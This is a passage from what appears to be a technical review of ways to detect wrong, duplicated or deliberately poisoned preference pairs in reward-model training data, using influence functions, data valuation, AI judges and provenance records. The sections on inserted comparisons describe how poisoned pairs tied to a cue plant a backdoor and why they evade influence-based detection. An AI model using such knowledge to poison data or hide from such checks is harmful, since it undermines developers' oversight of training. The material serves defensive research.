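Methods based on a model's own scores have a more basic problem. Training loss, model confidence and the reward margin all rank pairs in the same order, and a low margin can mean either that the label is wrong or that the comparison is difficult. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the lowest margins on the grounds that they are the most informative, while the margin method in the table removes them.

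The margin also depends on which model computes it. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a pair in which the chosen answer is wrong and the rejected answer is correct. The explicit reward is much higher for the wrong answer, but the language model's implicit reward is higher for the correct one (−3.4 versus −8.9).

Reward models are often confident even when people are divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, a public reward model with 27 billion parameters gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed, and still 0.76 when most of them had called the pair a tie. A committee of such models may therefore vote against labels that honestly record a minority preference. Reward models trained in the same study to predict a range of scores for each response were better at recognising pairs on which annotators disagree.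 A developer could use them to set aside contested pairs before searching for errors.

Self-influence, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* recommends for finding wrong labels, needs no validation set. It measures how much extra weight on a pair would lower the loss on that same pair. For a reward model with a trained last layer, its size is

(1 − σ)² φᵀH⁻¹φ,

so it is large when the pair contradicts the model and few other pairs involve the same features. The second condition can mislead. In the earlier example with 100 pairs split 80 to 20, a dissenting pair has a self-influence of 0.8²/16 = 0.04. If only five pairs involve a feature and they split 4 to 1, each of the four majority pairs has 0.2²/0.8 = 0.05. A reviewer who worked down the list would reach a probably correct label on a rare topic before a probably wrong one on a common topic.

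It is also possible to look for careless people instead of wrong labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ratings from ordinary chatbot users, whom nobody supervises. They propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η does so with probability

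1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ = 0.7, an attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random (η = 0) picks it 50% of the time. About 25 ratings separate the two at two standard errors. The calculation doesn't use the text, so it takes almost no computation. But it can't identify individual errors, and it is designed to detect random clicking rather than bias. Someone who always picks the longer answer may look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more.

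### When influence adds information

Computing time is no longer a strong argument against influence scores. At the speed Min and colleagues report for compressed gradients, scoring HH-RLHF would take about 18 hours, plus the time to train the reward model. The committee took six hours on four processors, which is similar, though differences in hardware prevent an exact comparison. The more important difference is that using influence scores requires trusted comparisons and a specific suspicion about what is wrong with the labels.

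Random errors share no pattern that a small validation set could reveal, so the set would have to cover every topic on which a label might be wrong. A committee of reward models or a current AI judge is a more natural choice for such errors, since both can already tell good answers from bad ones to some extent on most topics.

Influence is more promising when many labels are wrong in the same direction and the other judges may share the bias. Public reward models trained on labels from annotators who preferred long answers will tend to agree with labels that favour length. A validation set in which the preferred answers are concise can expose those labels, because it reflects the developer's preferences instead of the judges'. Influence also accounts for a pair's effect on the particular reward model, which outside judges can't measure. It is uncertain whether this requires the full influence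 function. Min and colleagues did not test gradient similarity as a detector, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that gradient similarity and influence functions largely agreed on which pairs were the most harmful.

A developer can also combine influence scores with a judge's verdicts. In the length experiment, influence flags 787 wrong labels and 4,709 right ones. Suppose the judge with 63% agreement then checks only these pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the influence scores. It would disagree with 496 of the wrong labels and 1,742 of the right ones. The developer would then flag 3.5 right labels for each wrong one instead of 6.0, but would find 50% of the errors instead of 80%.

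## Why are duplicated and related comparisons hard to detect?

If a dataset contains ten copies of a mislabelled pair, removing one hardly changes the reward model, because it is still trained on the other nine. Each copy has a small leave-one-out effect even when the ten together have a large one. Influence scores can therefore be lowest for the errors that occur most often. This problem, called masking, also affects the search for influential votes.

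### Ten copies of one error

In the earlier example with 100 pairs, 80 support a feature and 20 count against it. Suppose ten of those 20 are copies of one mistaken comparison. Each copy has an influence estimate of 0.05, the same as each of the other ten, so ranking the pairs by influence doesn't reveal which ones are copies.

| Copies removed | Sum of single estimates | Exact shift in w |
|---|---|---|
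| 1 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Removing all ten copies leaves 80 pairs against 10 and shifts w by ln 8 − ln 4 = ln 2 = 0.693. The sum of their individual estimated effects is too low because, as the copies are removed, the curvature falls from 16 to 8.9 and the pull of each remaining dissenting pair on w grows from 0.80 to 0.89.

Masking is mild here because 90 other pairs concern the same feature. It is much stronger when only the copies have the feature. In the next table, the copies all have the same label, and the developer adds the 0.05w² penalty from the Welsh example.

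| Copies | Fitted w | Pull of each copy | Removing one, estimated | Removing one, exact | Removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.163 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.106 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 0.034 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 3.36 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 5.25 |

Ten copies move w twice as far as a single pair does, but removing one of the ten has only a twentieth of the effect of removing the single pair. A reviewer who reads pairs in order of influence would therefore reach this error later if the data contained more copies of it. A more accurate influence function would not help, because with ten copies the estimate is already close to the exact leave-one-out effect.

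The scores shrink partly because the model fits the copies closely, which reduces their pull. The estimated effect of flipping a label doesn't include the pull, so it falls much less, from 4.2 for a single pair to 2.4 for one of ten copies. Ranking pairs by flip effect would make copies easier to notice, but it would also move every other well-fitted pair on a rare topic up the ranking. Using TracIn with early checkpoints should also help.

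Data Shapley also reduces masking, because it averages an example's effect over smaller datasets that contain fewer of the copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) compares Data Shapley with leave-one-out in a simplified setting where a model learns a group of examples as soon as it sees one member. If every group has at least two members, every example's leave-one-out effect is zero. Data Shapley instead divides a group's value equally among its members, so each of ten copies receives a tenth of it.

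### How repetition enters preference data

Preference data can be redundant without containing exact copies. An annotator who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs. When training adjusts only the last layer, the feature difference between the first and third responses is the first-to-second difference plus the second-to-third difference. The 36 pairs therefore cover at most eight independent directions, and removing one pair leaves others that imply the same preference. If the annotator mistakenly ranks the worst response first, that one mistake makes eight of the 36 labels wrong.

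Ouyang and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem when they trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on rankings of four to nine responses. When they shuffled the pairs from these rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight training steps. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same step. For such data, it makes more sense to estimate the influence of a whole ranking than of a single pair.

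Automatic methods can reuse responses even more. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates 20 responses per prompt and pairs those that meet a chosen criterion with those that violate it. If ten meet it and ten don't, they can form 100 pairs, with each response in ten of them. The method limits how many selected pairs may share a response, to keep a few responses from dominating the DPO training data. Without this limit, one misjudged response could produce ten wrong labels.

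Merging two datasets can add exact copies of comparisons that appear in both, possibly with opposite labels. Training data may also overlap with the benchmarks used to test reward models. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting biased reward models, started with 77,004 usable pairs from the public collection Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K and removed the 13.2% that overlapped with three benchmarks, leaving 66,850.

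Liu and colleagues counted a match if the prompts were the same after normalisation or if the texts shared 13 consecutive words. Their figure is not a rate of copied pairs, because the responses in a match may have been different and some stock phrases are 13 words long. The check also misses paraphrased prompts.

Overlap between the training and validation sets is a particular problem for influence scores. If the validation set contains an exact copy of a training pair, the pair's score on that copy is minus its self-influence, so the score is never positive. A mislabelled pair therefore looks helpful when its copy has the same wrong label.

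### Estimating the effect of a group

Group influence is how much a measurement changes when the developer retrains the model without a set of pairs. The usual estimate is the sum of the pairs' individual influence scores, as in the search for influential votes.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) shows that, for linear regression with a single coefficient, the shift exactly equals the total push of the removed examples divided by the remaining curvature. In the 100-pair reward model, the ten copies have a total push of 10 × 0.8 = 8 and account for 1.6 of the curvature, so the formula gives 8/(16 − 1.6) = 0.556. This is closer to the exact 0.693 than the sum of 0.50, but still too low because the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss also changes with w.

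Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive a related result for copies in linear regression. If each of c copies has leverage h, removing all of them has

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.01, the ratio is 11. With a leverage of 0.09, it is 91. The ratio has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as the copies come to supply all the curvature in their direction. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe the opposite case, cancellation, in which removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first.

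Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term for the way the validation loss bends. If Δ is the sum of the estimated weight shifts, their estimate is

change in validation loss ≈ g_valᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_valΔ,

where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. The second term contains one contribution for every two examples in the group, so for copies it grows with the square of their number.

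The estimate was tested by retraining models without groups of similar examples. The tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. In all six, adding the new term improved the estimate's rank correlation with the retraining results, by up to 0.67 over summing the scores alone.

But the second-order term corrects only how the loss responds to the weight shift, not the estimated shift itself. In the 100-pair example, removing the ten copies lowers the loss by 0.105 on a validation pair whose chosen response has the feature. Adding the scores predicts a drop of 0.100, which is closer than the second-order estimate of 0.080 because the sum's two errors nearly cancel. If the rejected response has the feature instead, the loss rises by 0.588, and the second-order term improves the prediction slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42.

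The interaction term is also weakest for copies that the model has memorised, because for two preference pairs a and b it is proportional to (1 − σₐ)(1 − σ_b). The ten copies in the second table have σ = 0.966, so this product is about 0.001.

Summing individual influences overestimates the effect of adding examples, whereas it underestimates the effect of removing them. The first copy of a new pair moves w by 1.63, so a sum would predict a shift of 16.3 for ten copies, but the actual shift is 3.36. Heo and colleagues encountered this problem when they chose 13,534 of about 270,000 example answers for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the answers with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven benchmarks, below the 63.0 for a random choice. With the interaction term, which penalises examples similar to those already chosen, the average was 66.9.

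### Searching for the most influential group

Even with a perfect way to estimate group influence, researchers would still have to choose which groups of comparisons to test, because there are far too many to test them all.

Sorting pairs by their individual scores is fast but can miss the copies. Suppose a probe margin depends on the copied feature and on ten other features. Each of the other features has one pair whose removal would lower the margin by 0.1, while removing a single copy would lower it by only 0.083. A developer who sorts by individual score to find the ten pairs that most support the margin would therefore select those ten pairs and none of the copies. Removing the selected pairs lowers the margin by 1.0, but removing all ten copies would lower it by 3.36.

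One remedy is to remove the most influential pair, refit the model, recalculate all the scores and repeat. Hu and colleagues compared this with sorting once by the original scores, using a regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits. The sets found by recalculating were more influential at every size they tried. Refitting after every removal takes little computation for a reward model's last layer but a lot for the whole network.

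Recalculation still fails in the example above. Removing one of the unrelated pairs leaves each copy's effect at 0.083, so the search never reaches the copies. If the search started with a copy, the effect of removing each additional copy would grow, reaching 1.63 for the last. Hu and colleagues prove that the same failure occurs in linear regression with clusters of copies.

Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this problem when there is a single coefficient. Their algorithm scores each example as its push plus η times its curvature, selects the k examples with the highest scores, and sets η to the shift that removing them would cause. It repeats these steps until the selection stops changing, which gives the most influential set of size k. The proof that this set is the most influential relies on the exact formula for linear regression, so it does not apply to a reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss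 and thousands of weights.

Grouping the data before scoring them is simpler. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues (2026) recommend this for choosing which data to keep in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* They prove that individual scores can fail badly even when they are exact. One of their constructions has eleven groups of ten copies, with one group slightly more valuable than the rest. The ten examples with the highest data Shapley values all come from that group, so together they are worth about a tenth as much as one example from each of ten groups.

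Patel and colleagues also show when individual scores are safe to use, assuming that more data never hurts and that returns diminish. If every example keeps at least a share s of its standalone value when all the others are present, choosing examples by leave-one-out effect achieves at least 1 − e^(−s) of the best possible value. This guarantee is 63% when examples don't overlap (s = 1), but only 5% at s = 0.05, which is roughly the share that each of the ten copies in the second table keeps.

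### Finding copies directly

Finding exact copies doesn't require influence scores. A program can put each comparison's two responses in alphabetical order, join them to the prompt and look for identical strings. It should ignore the label so that it also finds copies with opposite labels. The developer can find lightly edited copies by looking for shared sequences of words, and paraphrases by looking for comparisons with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

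Gradients offer another way to group comparisons. Two copies of a comparison have gradients with a cosine of 1 if their labels match and −1 if their labels are opposite, however closely the model fits them. With the compressed gradients that Min and colleagues store, comparing 100,000 pairs with each other takes about 5 billion dot products, or under ten seconds on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second. This method could also group comparisons that use different words but teach the model the same thing.

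Text matching is less reliable for related comparisons. Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well each method finds sentences with a given property, rather than copies. Keyword search did as well as the best influence method on word order in questions, but worse on facts and on words such as "anymore".

After finding a group of related comparisons, a developer can't tell from the text alone whether the group matters or whether its label is wrong. Someone can read one member to check the label, and the developer can refit the last layer without the group to measure its joint effect. Automatically deleting repeats would be a mistake where several annotators judged the same pair, because keeping only the majority label discards their disagreement. If four of five annotators preferred one response, keeping all five labels gives a fitted probability of 0.8 for that response.

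None of the reward-model studies described so far tested whether attribution could find planted copies of a preference pair. The nearest evidence comes from the length experiment by Min and colleagues, in which the flipped labels all shared one bias. Those errors were spread over different texts, and many correctly labelled pairs contradicted them, so they were harder for the model to fit closely than exact copies on a rare topic would be.

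The linear datamodeling score would be a poor test of masking. A random half of a large dataset leaves out all ten copies of a pair only about once in 1,000 draws, so the retrained models would almost never show the effect of removing the whole group. Hu and colleagues also say that the score assumes influences are additive, which may favour methods that make the same assumption.

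## Can attribution find comparisons that were inserted on purpose?

Attribution can find poisoned training examples when the developer already has a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour, although many methods fail even then. It is much less reliable without such a prompt. Most of the evidence comes from language models trained on example answers. No published test seems to cover preference pairs poisoned to steer a reward model.

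### Three situations

How hard the search is depends on what the developer knows at the start:

- The developer has seen the bad behaviour and can reproduce it. For example, a user reports that the reward model prefers dangerous answers whenever the prompt contains a certain word.
- The developer suspects a kind of behaviour, such as a preference for unsafe answers or for praise of one company, but has no example of it.
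- The developer knows nothing and wants to check whether the data are clean.

An influence score here measures a training pair's effect on a query, which is one or more validation comparisons. If the query doesn't involve the bad behaviour, the pairs that cause that behaviour will hardly affect the result.

Suppose a reward model has two weights. The first applies to correct answers, and the second applies to correct answers only when the prompt contains a certain cue. The data include 1,000 ordinary pairs, of which 800 have the correct answer marked as chosen and 200 are labelling errors. Ten poisoned pairs contain the cue, and all of them have the wrong answer marked as chosen. With a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the second weight, the fitted weights are 1.38 and −4.45. The model therefore prefers the correct answer by a margin of 1.38 on ordinary prompts, but the wrong one by 3.07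 when the cue is present.

The table shows how much removing one pair should raise the correct answer's margin, according to the influence function.

| Pair removed | Query without the cue | Query with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling error | 0.0050 | 0.0009 |
| Poisoned pair | 0.00005 | 0.085 |

All 200 ordinary errors rank far above the poisoned pairs when the query lacks the cue, but when the query includes it, each poisoned pair has about 90 times the influence of an ordinary error. Even then, masking hides the poisoned pairs' combined effect. Removing all ten would raise the margin by 4.45, which is 52 times the estimate for removing one.

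The developer needs a query comparison that contains the cue, but doesn't need to know which answer the attacker favoured. Swapping the query's label multiplies its gradient by a negative number, which reverses the ranking and moves the poisoned pairs from one end to the other.

### When the developer can reproduce the behaviour

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the query in a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with answers. In about a tenth of the examples, the prompt contained a cue and the answer was wrong. In another tenth, the cue appeared in a different context and the answer was correct. The attribution methods had to find the examples that paired the cue with a wrong answer.

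The next table gives the average precision of TracIn, which adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints. Average precision is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first in the ranking, and about 0.105 for a random order.

| Query | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Without the cue | 0.308 | 0.165 |

With the cue and the correct answer, the result is below chance because the poisoned examples train the model against that answer and therefore rank at the bottom. The 0.165 figure varied so much between training runs that it may not differ from chance.

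These results use the model's raw score for the answer option. When Li and colleagues instead used the loss over the whole response, the best result fell from 0.872 to 0.481, probably because most of the words were unrelated to the wrong answer. Reward models may avoid this problem because they give each response a single score.

To check that the top-ranked examples had caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues removed 500 of them and retrained the model. The cue then produced the wrong answer 5% of the time, down from 81%. Removing every poisoned example had about the same effect.

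But TracIn was the only gradient method to exceed 0.23 with any measurement. The others included gradient similarity at a single checkpoint and LESS, a version of TracIn that uses cosines and accounts for the optimiser. TracIn did nearly as well on Gemma 2 (0.855) as on Qwen3, but reached only 0.464 on Llama 3.1.

The same group had found gradient methods even weaker a year earlier. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 example answers, 5% of them poisoned. Their queries contained both the cue and the bad response, yet the gradient method DataInf had an average precision of only 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. Min and colleagues used the same method on reward models.

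The 2025 paper proposes an alternative called RepT, which represents each example with two vectors: the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its internal state at the start of the response. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vector and the query's. Its average precision rounded to 1.000 on all three models.

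The near-perfect result is probably due partly to the test's design, since every example with the cue was poisoned and a method only had to recognise the cue. In the 2026 experiment, which did not include RepT, half of the examples with the cue were harmless. A plain comparison of internal states put these harmless examples in its top tenth about twice as often as chance would.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

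Random variation between training runs makes poisoned examples harder to find, because an example can look important in one run and irrelevant in the next. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by treating influence as a hypothesis test. The test involves two large, hypothetical groups of models, one trained with a certain example and one without it, with the same quantity measured on every model. The example is influential if a single measurement is enough to tell which group a model came from.

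Such a test can make two kinds of error. Let α be the share of models trained with the example that the test wrongly assigns to the other group, and β the share of models trained without it that the test fails to spot. If the measurements in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The number μ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and f-INE uses it as the influence score. At μ = 2, a test with 5% false alarms misses 36% of the models trained without the example. At μ = 0, it misses 95%, which is no better than guessing.

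Data points with the same average effect can still differ in ways that matter. In an example from the paper, removing one data point raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. A developer who retrains once will probably benefit only from removing the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best may gain more from removing the second. Panda and colleagues argue that a single number is still enough in practice, because training consists of many small steps whose combined effect approaches a normal distribution.

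Training hundreds of models would take too much computation, so f-INE collects its measurements during one run:

1. At each of 100 checkpoints, compute the gradient similarity between the query and a random batch that includes the example, and between the query and a random batch that doesn't.
2. Subtract the similarities from a second model, to reduce the correlation between checkpoints.
3. Try every threshold for separating the two sets of values, and keep the μ with the largest magnitude.

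LESS also uses gradient similarities from several checkpoints, but it averages them.

Panda and colleagues added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen example answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the combined set. The queries were ten multiple-choice questions on each topic, each answered with the negative option, so they were direct examples of the biased behaviour. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random order. A reviewer reading f-INE's top 20% would still see about six ordinary examples for each biased one. f-INE also did better than LESS on abortion, and its scores varied less between training runs.

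The improvement seems to come from unusual checkpoints. One subtly biased example scored 2.64 with f-INE but only 0.04 with LESS, because its gradient resembled the query's at a few checkpoints but not on average. Keeping the largest μ makes f-INE sensitive to such examples, but also to extreme values that occur by chance. The 100 checkpoints also come from one run rather than from independent runs, so it is unclear how well μ describes the variation between separately trained models.

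### When the cause lies in another topic

A developer may see a behaviour clearly even though the training examples that caused it are about something else. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary chat examples. The query was 71 misaligned answers from the trained model, 67 of them to a single question about gender roles.

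To test the attribution methods, Epifano deleted groups of 685 training examples, retrained the model after each deletion and measured how much less likely the 71 answers became. The table gives the Spearman correlation between this change and the group's total attribution score. Epifano chose the method and its settings on ten development groups, then tested them on 20 new groups drawn at random.

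| Method | Development groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with damping (selected) | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| AI judge that reads the content | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| True labels (poisoned or not) | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Random scores | −0.60 | 0.24 |

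On the new groups, random scores would fall between −0.44 and 0.44 in 95% of cases, so no method did detectably better than chance. The high development scores are misleading partly because six of the ten development groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, which made them unusually easy for gradient methods.

But the test provides little evidence about whether influence scores can locate poisoned examples, since it failed even with the true labels. Half of the training examples were poisoned, so a random group of 685 contains about 342 poisoned ones, give or take 13. Groups this similar have similar effects, and retraining with a different random seed also changed the results considerably.

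Of the 685 examples that the selected influence method ranked highest, 526 (77%) were poisoned, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The AI judge, which read the examples, did far better, and all but one of its top 685 were poisoned.

Epifano gave up on using attribution to find the examples and chose the rows to study in advance. The selected method had not reached the 0.5 correlation that Epifano required, and scoring the data with all the methods took 11.7 hours on an H100 processor, while the judge cost a few dollars. Attribution also estimates the effect of deleting an example, but Epifano wanted to know the benefit of correcting it.

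The judge's task was easy because anyone who knows medicine can recognise bad medical advice by reading it. A reader can learn much less from the content of a preference pair alone when both answers are acceptable and an honest annotator could have chosen the same label.

### When the developer suspects a kind of behaviour

The safety task in DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, covers the second situation. Its queries come from the same collections as the hidden unsafe examples, so they resemble those examples but don't show what the trained model does wrong. In the harder version, the ordinary data also include safe responses to dangerous requests.

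The table gives the average precision over three collections of unsafe examples, where random ranking would score below 0.01. The last two rows show classifiers that use the text but not the trained model.

| Method | Trained model | Ordinary chat only | Safe responses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
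| EK-FAC | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| DataInf | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.552 | 0.304 |
| WildGuard | None | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | None | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Attribution methods can find inserted data far better than chance with only a rough idea of what to look for. But they partly detect the topic, so they also flag the safe responses that developers add to protect the model. This confusion could be worse in preference data, where a correctly labelled safety comparison and its poisoned version may contain the same prompt and the same two responses, and differ only in the label. Activation similarity could not tell them apart unless it included the label, whereas the gradient changes sign with the label.

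Classifiers also vary in quality. OpenAI's moderation tool scored only 0.269 in the easier version, well below every attribution method in the table.

### When the developer knows nothing

A developer without a query can rank examples by the size of their influence score, ignoring its sign. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for models that summarise text. The top 20% of the ranking contained 87 to 89% of the poisoned examples, and the top 10% contained 71 to 73%. A second filter then checks the content of the top 20%.

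The paper argues that poisoned examples must have an unusually large influence to change the model's behaviour. But each example in a group need not have a large influence, because a model that has learned what the examples share fits all of them closely. In the two-weight example, a poisoned pair pulls on the weights with a strength of only 0.04, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary error.

Self-influence, a pair's effect on its own loss, doesn't pick out the poisoned pairs either. It is 0.0038 for each poisoned pair and 0.0040 for each ordinary error, so a reviewer who started with the highest values would read all 200 errors before reaching the first poisoned pair. Measuring self-influence at early checkpoints should help, as it does with duplicates.

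### What is known for reward models

Min and colleagues ran the closest test on a reward model, looking at length and flattery. The flipped labels in each experiment all pushed the model in one direction, as they would in an attack, and influence scores detected them better than chance. But both biases show up on ordinary prompts, where many correctly labelled pairs also affect them. The experiments don't show whether influence scores would detect pairs that affect the model only when a cue is present.

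Other work on preference data has the same gap. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias looked for ordinary annotation noise in one small dataset. *SAFER* proposes using interpretable safety features to identify problematic annotations, but its experiments used those features both to choose which labels to flip and to clean the original data, so they don't test detection independently.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study from ETH Zürich, examines a reward model that is known to be poisoned. It is a publicly released model with 7 billion parameters from the earlier backdoor study, and a tenth of its training examples were poisoned. The ETH researchers extracted features from the model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder, then trained a small classifier on them to recognise comparisons in which the cue had reversed the model's preference.

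On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the classifier had an AUC of 0.982 with the sparse features and 0.611 with the raw internal states. Suppressing the features that the cue activated restored the right preference in 95.1% of the comparisons with the cue, and 95.6% of the judgements on ordinary comparisons stayed correct.

This method finds suspicious inputs to a finished reward model, not the training pairs responsible. It also needs examples with the cue to train the classifier, which puts it in the first situation. It could still help with the search, because the sparse features showed which words in a prompt activated them, and those words included the cue in the published examples. Once a developer has isolated the cue, a text search finds every training pair that contains it, without attribution. Influence scores are more useful when the developer can reproduce the behaviour but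 can't tell what in the prompt causes it, or when the poisoned pairs share a theme but no particular word.

Simple statistics are poor at detecting poisoned preference pairs, at least in image generation. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that detectors based on low reward or a low margin had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.67, and caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

To test attribution directly, researchers could train a reward model on data that includes known poisoned pairs, compute influence scores for queries with and without the cue, and count how many of the poisoned pairs rank near the top in each case.

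### Defences that need no attribution

A developer can also make poisoned pairs easier to trace by recording who wrote each prompt, which model produced each response, and who chose each label and when. If one pair turns out to be malicious, the developer can then review everything else from the same source, however little each pair influenced the reward model.

Provenance records would also make influence scores more useful, because a developer could average the scores by annotator. These averages may be good enough to decide whose work to check, even if the scores are too noisy to judge single pairs. Suppose the scores separate good and bad pairs with an AUC of 0.71, as in the flattery experiment, and are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups. If their errors are independent, averaging over 50 pairs would almost perfectly separate an annotator whose labels are all bad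 from an honest one. If only ten of the 50 labels are bad, the AUC for separating the two annotators is about 0.78.

Limiting the number of pairs per annotator restricts the damage one person can do. The smallest change in the backdoor study involved about 210 pairs, so with a limit of 30 pairs each, it would have taken at least seven people. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference already averaged only about 20 to 30 ratings each. Such a limit requires the developer to verify that different accounts belong to different people, and it doesn't protect the data after labelling.

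Asking several people to label each pair helps most on clear comparisons. If 1% of annotators are dishonest and each pair has one label, they control about 1,000 of 100,000 labels. If three randomly assigned people vote and the honest ones agree, two of the three have to be dishonest to change the result, which happens for about 30 pairs. On close comparisons, where the two honest annotators may disagree, one dishonest vote can still decide the label. Discarding pairs with split votes would prevent this but would also remove honest disagreement from the data.

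AI review of the content needs neither a query nor a trained reward model, and it beat attribution in Epifano's comparison and in the harder version of DATE-LM. But the reviewer usually considers one pair at a time, so it may approve every pair if each label is defensible and only the pattern across many pairs is suspicious.

Grouping an AI judge's verdicts can reveal patterns that single verdicts don't. Suppose 200 pairs with flipped labels share an unusual word, and the judge contradicts 63% of flipped labels but also 37% of correct ones. Its verdict on any one pair is weak evidence, but over the 200 pairs it would contradict about 126 labels, compared with about 74 if the labels were correct. Chance typically changes that number by only about seven, so the difference would stand out even if the developer checked a million words. Some words will stand out for innocent reasons, such as belonging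 to a specialised topic that the judge doesn't understand, so a person would still have to read a few of the pairs.

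## What happens when flagged pairs are removed, relabelled or rewritten?

The strongest practical test of a ranking is to edit the flagged pairs, retrain the model and see whether the fault shrinks. For reward models, this has produced gains in accuracy that are either small or measured without a proper control. In DPO, editing flagged pairs has sharply reduced one fault, compliance with harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, removing flagged examples has often worked no better than removing random ones.

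Removing flagged pairs has to work better than removing equally many at random, because any removal leaves less data and, with a fixed number of passes, fewer training steps. Either can change a model, whatever the missing pairs contained. When Zhang and colleagues dropped 36% of their pairs at random, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model fell by 2.8 points on one test. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points when 48% were dropped at random. For relabelling, the equivalent control is to switch the labels of equally many random pairs.

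### Removing pairs from a reward model's data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the pairs with the most harmful influence scores from about 8,500 comparisons of summaries, then retrained their 1-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. Accuracy improved most when they removed 10% of the pairs, rising 1.5 points over training on the full data. When they removed 15%, accuracy was about the same as with the full data.

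The 1.5-point gain is not statistically significant. If two reward models judge 11% of the test pairs differently, as Wu found after flipping 10% of the labels, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on 1,000 pairs is √(0.11/1000), or about 1.05 points. Variation between training runs adds to that error. Detecting a 1.5-point gain at two standard errors would take about 2,000 test pairs and several random seeds.

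When 10% of the pairs were removed, choosing them with influence functions gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random or by gradient similarity, which did no better than random. But influence functions and gradient similarity largely agreed on which pairs were worst, so the difference in accuracy between them probably comes from the few pairs on which they disagreed, and could plausibly be due to chance.

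The task was also hard because the team left out the original posts to save computation. The reward model's input therefore lacked the text needed to judge whether a summary was accurate. The 100 validation pairs were a random sample from the same source, which is a poor guide to systematic errors.

Removing helpful pairs had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance when the team dropped the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, but only to about 56% when they dropped the 30% that the influence function ranked as most helpful. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the model learns something new from helpful pairs, in directions where the curvature is low, so gradient similarity loses little by ignoring curvature. They suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs because these contradict what the model has learned from many others.

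A simple count shows why a reward model is easier to damage than to improve. Suppose 65 of 100 pairs favour a feature and 35 count against it. Removing 30 of the 65 leaves 35 on each side, so the model no longer favours the feature. Removing 30 of the 35 leaves 65 against 5, which widens the score margins, but the model already preferred responses with the feature, so its accuracy stays the same and an accuracy test may not detect the improvement.

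### Switching labels in a reward model's data

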